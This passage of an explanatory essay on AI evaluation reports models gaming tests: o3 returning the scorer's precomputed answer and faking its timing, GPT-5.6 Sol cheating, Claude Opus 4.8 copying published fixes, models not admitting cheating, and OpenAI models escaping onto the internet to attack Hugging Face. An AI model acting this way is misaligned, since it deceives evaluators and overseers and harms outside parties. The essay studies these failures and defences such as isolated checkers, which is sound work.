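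A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four repairs reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The researchers therefore repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times on four better-designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

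Zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploit, which does not prove safety, just as a failed attack on a classifier does not prove the classifier safe. Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws.

Repairs of this kind did little to help SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the original design. If the agent's work and the checker run together, blocking one way to score without doing the work leaves others open, so the designers have to separate the two.

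### Models that cheat without being asked

BenchJack shows what an agent could do if told to look for flaws, but models also exploit flaws without being told to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, whose output the scorer would compare with a known correct answer. The model's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly.

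The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have prompted the hacking as well as making it easier. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the higher rate.

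Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Explicit instructions did not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the rise could easily be chance. People working on METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

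Later models have made the problem harder to ignore. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (by the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

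| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which seems the most sensible of the three if a model should have to earn its score. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low.

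That question also arises in a study by Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up the published fix, usually on the web and sometimes in the project's stored history, instead of working it out. When Cursor removed that history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

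So the model retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points without that option, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks anyway. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so copied fixes may not explain the whole drop.

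Newer models don't always cheat more. Jain found smaller gaps for the GPT models, without the same increase from one version to the next. Rogero cites one other study that found more cheating among more capable models, except for Claude models, and one that found less.

Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on security tasks tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. In METR's 2025 study, by contrast, o3 usually described its hacks openly.

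Even with open descriptions, detection was incomplete. METR compared two methods on the same runs of an earlier Claude model, inspecting unusually high scores and having a language model read the records. Both methods found the same two cases, but the language model found two more that score inspection missed, and score inspection found one that the language model missed. Even when a program does the scoring, people may still have to judge whether a pass was honest. In one task, o3 often tried to read a file of answers that didn't exist. METR called this reward hacking, though it acknowledged that it might not be cheating.

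### Where the check has to run

The clearest remedy is to run the check where the system being tested can't alter it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published scientific models and never have access to the final test data. A separate agent calculates each score with a standard program rather than the first agent's code, and another checks the record of the run for signs of gaming.

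Separation is easy when the result is only data, such as an altered picture, because the checker can read it on another machine and run its own copy of the classifier on it. Separation is harder when the result is a program, because the checker has to run it. One solution is to run the submitted program in a closed environment while a second program, which it can't reach, sends the inputs and checks the outputs. The submitted program can then affect only its own answers. Hiding or locking the tests may not be enough. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace them without the password and score 100%.

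Final-state checks are the hardest to protect from tampering, because the agent is supposed to change the environment that the checker reads. *OpenComputer* puts its checking programs on the simulated desktop before the agent starts and runs them there after it finishes. An agent that can only use the mouse and keyboard in ordinary applications may have little chance to tamper with them, but one with a command line has more. Evaluators could instead inspect copies of the files and databases on a clean machine, but they would miss information that exists only while an application is running, such as the contents of an unsaved document.

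The test environment also has to contain the agent. Rogero describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI noticed only when that system crashed, and the models found another way to use it within days of the repair.

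A perfectly isolated checker would still have passed the agent that did nothing on τ-bench, because that agent altered nothing. It would also have passed the fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 copied from the web, because they worked. Designers have to address the first problem in the scoring rules and the second by limiting what the agent can look up. Jain points out that such limits aren't right for every test, since programmers normally use the web and a project's history, and some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent does the same.

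## How checked success compares with expert judgement

Experts can find fault with work that has passed every automatic test, and they can judge work that no program could grade. When asked to do either, they have usually rated AI systems well below what benchmark scores would suggest. But experts often disagree with one another, so some of the difference may come from them.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

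In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of open-source projects said whether they would merge 296 changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one maintains pytest (which runs tests). The changes were for 95 tasks from these three projects, which made up 19% of the benchmark. Five models had attempted the tasks, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

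Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would in ordinary work, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written them. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew that the changes had passed some tests. The conditions favoured the agents because METR deleted debugging files they had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

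The share of attempts that the maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Some of this gap comes from the maintainers' inconsistency. To measure that, METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap to 24.2 points.

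Together, the two gaps reveal the averages behind them. If *p* is the share of attempts that passed the tests and *m* is the share that the maintainers would merge, then

*p* − *m* = 34.9

*p* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives *m* ≈ 23% and *p* ≈ 58%. The maintainers would have merged about two in five of the passing changes, or a little under three in five after the adjustment. METR's own summary is that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged, even after adjusting for inconsistency.

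The adjustment is the same as the earlier correction for imperfect tests, with *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its standard 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, which would give an adjusted gap of about 16 to 30 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The evidence for a sizeable gap is good, but the 24-point estimate is rough.

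The gap also depends on which changes METR counted:

| Changes counted | Tests minus maintainers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| All, adjusted | 24.2 |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 |

With only one maintainer for pytest and one for Sphinx, nobody can say whether pytest has higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

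The maintainers were sometimes strict. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes, although they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. METR therefore tried an easier standard, which counted a change as successful if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met it. Under this standard, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half as high as their test scores, so minor objections don't explain the gap.

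### Why maintainers turned changes down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, and others fixed it but broke other code. These were false acceptances by the tests. The remaining rejections were usually about code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This code may have worked, but the maintainers also needed code that other people could maintain, so passing the tests was only a proxy for what the project needed. Better tests would catch more of the bugs but would do little about working code that is unpleasant to read.

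The reasons attempts failed varied from model to model, and a test score alone would have hidden most of these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The next model, Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

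METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it reviewed 31 failing changes on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. The audits of SWE-bench Verified would suggest more such errors, but METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random. Correcting for the one error made little difference to the results.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR also converted both measures into time horizons, which for Sonnet 4.5 were about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take a person very long.

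METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Maintainers who turned down a change were requesting revisions, not rejecting it permanently. The agents might have made those revisions if they had received the requests, and better initial instructions might have prevented some of the complaints. The study also doesn't directly measure models released since Sonnet 4.5.

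It followed a smaller METR study from August 2025, which compared "algorithmic" scoring by tests with "holistic" scoring by METR's own reviewers on 18 tasks, using one model. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects and knew they were reading AI-written code, and METR had no human-written changes with which to measure their consistency. The tasks were much bigger, however, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study's sample from SWE-bench Verified. The later study is more reliable, but it covers small fixes, and METR warns against comparing the results directly.

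### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Experts can also find differences between systems that score about the same on benchmarks. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied in November 2026. Epoch AI also gave both models, and four others, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

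*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use the same rubric for a model as for a person, and the score is the share of rubric items that the work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

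Hong and colleagues consider a 65% score a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or send back work of that quality from an employee. A model with that score isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since the items it meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the 22% was correct, but only someone who understood the experiment could see that the figure resulted from a mistake in the set-up.

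The approach began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher, Anson Ho, picked three real tasks from their own job and judged that AI agents failed all three.

Grading of this kind is limited because the work comes from one research organisation. A law firm or a hospital might rank the models differently. There is also a selection effect. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model can do them, it is less surprising that no model meets the standard on any that remain. The 17-point difference between the two leading models is harder to explain this way, since both were given the same tasks.

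Low scores from human graders can also rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each AI submission with one from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8.

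### Research graded by people who had done it

Open-ended research may have no test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

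The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing time for experiments and full web access. They completed all the engineering, including repairs to faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers with code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

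The authors rejected both papers, which received 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after testing on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

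Agents have done well on research tasks where a program scores the result, such as making a small model train faster. On these tasks, an agent can keep trying changes and retain whatever raises the score. The agents in this study had no such score. When AI reviewers criticised the foundations of the work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

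Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They argue that the agents' papers were too poor for any of this to have changed the verdicts, and they released the reviews for others to check. That seems plausible for scores of 1 and 2, but a paper near the borderline would be a harder test of the method.

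The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. The agent again made no new contribution, although this time it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found a real set of changing data. Before the main runs, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, so the rejections didn't surprise them much. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

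### How often experts agree

Kirgis and colleagues chose not to send the agents' papers to a conference for anonymous review, partly because such reviews are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the variation in the scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because most submissions are rejected, this means a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For instance, if each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and only 12 are on both lists, they disagree about 24 papers, and each has rejected half of what the other accepted.

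The best figures on agreement about ordinary professional work come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which ask for documents such as spreadsheets and slide decks and take an expert about seven hours on average. To grade the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, an expert in the occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional, and chose the better or declared a tie.

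Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Grading one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of full-time work (perhaps less, since an expert could rank several pieces of work at once).

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts' verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same piece of work,

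agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two experts score 1 if they make the same choice, 0.5 if one prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they make opposite choices. The average was 70.8%. Two people who chose a winner by tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts' average was only 20.8 percentage points above chance.

A simple model shows what this means for a single verdict. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently gets it right with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

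*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.708

and *q* is about 0.82. One expert would then be wrong on nearly one comparison in five. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to use three graders. But some disagreements may have no correct answer, because two competent accountants can want different things from the same spreadsheet. Adding graders then gives a better estimate of average opinion without settling who is right.

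Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. The experts may have recognised some models by their style, even though the outputs were unlabelled. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Appearance also affected the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. A client may reasonably care about both, but someone who only needs correct calculations would learn more from a program that checked them than from knowing which model won overall.

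### Models as judges

Experts are expensive, which is a reason to use a model as the judge instead. Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5, and it agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time by the same formula, about five points less than the experts agreed with one another. In the simple model above, the gap in accuracy is larger, at about eight points, because such a judge is right on about 74% of comparisons and a single expert on 82%.

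The judge agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models, and other research has found that models often favour their own answers. Hong reports that models also preferred their own work to better work by people on Epoch AI's tasks. A bias like this is worse for a ranking than random mistakes, because running more comparisons won't remove it. Agreement was also highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so a judge may look most reliable on the comparisons evaluators least need help with. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, partly because it had no internet access, and they still recommend human experts.

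Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may share a bias. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that three small model judges from different companies agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time on GDPval tasks. Near misses don't count as agreement here, so these figures aren't comparable with the 70.8% for experts.

More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a language model a better grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, tested five ways to have a model score a single piece of work against a rubric, including splitting the rubric into separate criteria and using software to improve the instructions automatically. The simplest method, which gave the model the whole rubric at once, did best across four benchmarks that experts had already graded. RAND still describes existing model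 judges as biased and out of line with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake.

The study of research agents doesn't settle how useful model judges are. The agents could send their drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones among minor complaints and usually returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear failure. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Having it review the original authors' papers as well would help to distinguish these possibilities.

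## What checkable tasks can say about general capability

People often treat a benchmark score as evidence of much more than performance on the benchmark. If a model solves 90% of a set of programming tasks, a manager may conclude that it programs well, which assumes that the tasks measure programming skill. Concluding that it could do most of a programmer's job also assumes that the checkable part of the job resembles the rest, and concluding that it is generally intelligent also assumes that skill at programming comes with skill elsewhere. A low score can mislead too, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than inability.

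### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe an ability such as intelligence directly. A score may leave out part of the ability or depend on something else. SWE-bench Verified has both faults. Its tests don't check code quality, so maintainers would reject many passing changes. Some tests also require names that an agent can only guess or remember.

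*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's validation and much worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but a prediction based on that is of little use to the doctor who prescribed them. Even a perfectly computed accuracy score would not have measured the tool's ability to give early warning.

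Validity also depends on what people do with a score. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, draws on earlier work on benchmark design to argue that evaluators have to know which conclusion or decision a score is meant to support. A SWE-bench score is reasonable evidence about which of two models will fix more small faults in Python projects, but poor evidence about whether either model could replace the team that maintains those projects.

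### Which tasks become benchmarks

A benchmark score may not represent other kinds of work, even if it measures its own kind of task well, because people choose benchmark tasks partly for being checkable. According to Wei, nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years had answers that everyone could agree on and that a computer could check reliably, in seconds and in large numbers. Benchmarks without these properties would struggle to become popular.

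Suppose that checkable tasks make up 30% of a job, and that a system succeeds at 90% of them and at 50% of the rest. Its overall success rate is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 27% + 35% = 62%

An employer who saw only the benchmark would expect an overall rate of 90%. If nobody had measured the other 70% of the job, the overall rate could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Improving from 90% to 100% on the checkable tasks would add only 3 points to the overall rate, while the same 10-point gain on the other tasks, from 50% to 60%, would add 7.

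The calculation treats the tasks as separate. If every project needed one task of each kind, and the two outcomes were independent, only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of projects would succeed.

Selection can also make a benchmark score too low. Designers often discard tasks that models solve easily, so a benchmark may be harder than ordinary checkable work in the same field. The example assumes this effect is small.

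METR has tried to measure more of what checkable tasks miss. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended tasks to the software tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of the added tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

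Newsroom America also reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below" it a year ago. Apparently a design can barely clear METR's bar without being useful to METR. The change still suggests that models are improving at this work, although Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

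### Training on what a program can check

Developers now train models with the same kind of checker that benchmarks use. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula that one common method, GRPO, uses to weight attempt *i*:

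*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training moves the model towards the two right attempts and away from the other six. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

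Developers can score attempts at mathematics and programming tasks on a huge scale because nobody has to read them. To score an essay or a research plan, they need a judge, which is often another model with a rubric. Yang and colleagues point out that the judge's scores are still proxies for the real objective.

A benchmark of checkable tasks covers the work that developers can most easily train models to do, so the gap between success rates on checkable tasks and other tasks can widen from one model to the next. Suppose an older model succeeded at 60% of checkable tasks and 45% of other tasks. Someone who assumed a constant gap of 15 points would expect a new model that scored 90% on checkable tasks to succeed at 75% of the others. If training had improved mainly the checkable skills, the true figure might be only 50%.

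The pace of progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks. Progress on the first three sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration, because companies also began to use more computing power for each answer at about the same time.

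### Verifier's law

Wei has turned the training argument into a general claim called verifier's law. It holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five parts:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
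4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Hard-to-verify tasks seldom become benchmarks, so there is little to compare the solved ones with, which weakens this evidence. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence. Mathematicians chose those problems long before anyone wanted to test AI on them, and Wei had predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties. A formal proof lacks the fifth property because it either passes or fails, so in this respect AI has gone further than Wei predicted.

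WeirdML is evidence on the other side. A program scores it by the accuracy of the classifiers that models build, yet progress on it did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that its conditions are unlike those of recent training, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools. If so, models improve fastest at what developers choose to train, and being checkable only makes a task a convenient choice. (There was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.)

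The law is also hard to refute because it covers only "solvable" tasks. For example, factors are easy to check, but nobody knows a practical way to find those of a 600-digit product of two large primes. A defender of the law can reply that this task isn't solvable in practice, or that AI hasn't solved it yet. Models can learn some skills without a checker. They learned to write fluent prose, which is hard to check, by imitating a vast amount of human writing.

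The law seems right as a tendency, but even a tendency makes it harder to infer general capability from checkable tasks. The more training favours those tasks, the less a high score on them shows about performance on the rest. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, is an extreme case. It can work on a single problem, such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, and keep the solution that scores best. Training and test problems are then the same. This is fine if the goal is to solve that problem, but a record packing is little evidence of how well the system would do on a different one.

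### How far scores move together

The choice of tasks would matter less if models that did well on one benchmark always did well on the others. The ECI depends partly on this idea, since it gives each model a single number. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The mathematics index, which Epoch AI scaled to be comparable with the ECI, shows how an index like this can work. It assumes that the probability of a model answering a question correctly is

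1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability gives 73%, and two units give 88%. Software finds the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best match all the recorded answers, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests.

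Each model gets only one *θ*. If a model is excellent at geometry and poor at algebra, its *θ* will be somewhere in the middle and predict neither result well. So such an index is most useful when scores on different tasks are correlated.

Scores from different years nearly always rise together, because later models tend to be better at everything. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores also rise together between the ages of five and twelve, but shoe size doesn't help predict which of two ten-year-olds reads better. A fairer test compares models released at about the same time. Hong found Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work despite their near tie on the ECI, which suggests that the index can miss large differences, though one pair of models can't show how common such differences are.

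Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, the step from no successes to a few could transform science, while later steps of the same size would matter much less. Lewis accepts that scores can usually put models in the right order, but argues that they can't show how much better one model is than another, or whether capability is accelerating. On this view, the increase in the index's growth rate from 6 to 14 points a year doesn't mean that models are becoming useful more than twice as fast.

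Attempts to convert the index into practical terms appear to overstate what AI can do in company work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for AI used inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By the first ratio, a model estimated to manage 33-hour tasks would manage only one-hour tasks. Some of the difference may come from the conversion, and company work is not a standard set of tasks. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, so these two factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

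### A chasm or a preview

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they object to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Most of the evaluations behind those forecasts, they argue, use tasks where success is easy to verify. They cite the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected both research papers that agents had written.

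That experiment is good evidence of a gap, but two papers written at about the same time can't show that the gap is growing. METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that models are getting better at open-ended work as well. The gap could still be growing if they are improving faster on verifiable tasks. For example, if success rose from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 30% to 50% on open-ended ones, the gap would double from 20 points to 40. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models, which should help show whether the gap is growing.

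The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same unevenness. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize) in 88 hours.

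Patel concedes that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics where checking matters most, such as finding counterexamples, though AI also proved VP ≠ VNP ten days after Patel's essay, so the progress is not confined to counterexamples. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. The goal in mathematics is understanding, as the Fields medallists also argued, whereas AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much mind if nobody knows why a method works.

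Patel also argues that progress in AI has come largely from persistence and from combining known ideas, which models are already good at. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Researchers had already seen the promise of its main ingredient, attention, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text. A friend of Patel's who works in AI believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

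A machine able to try thousands of combinations would plausibly have found some of these methods sooner, but the comparison with mathematics is doubtful. A program can check a proof quickly and get the same answer every time, whereas testing a training method means training a model, which is slow and gives slightly different results on each run. AI research therefore meets Wei's second and fourth conditions less well than mathematics does. Somebody also has to choose the direction of the research, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

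Even Patel doesn't infer general capability directly from success in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. Patel's forecast relies on the assumptions that AI research is unusually well suited to AI and that automated research will then supply what the models lack. If AI research turned out to be more like ordinary open-ended work, the success in mathematics would support a much weaker conclusion.

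### Scoring an invention

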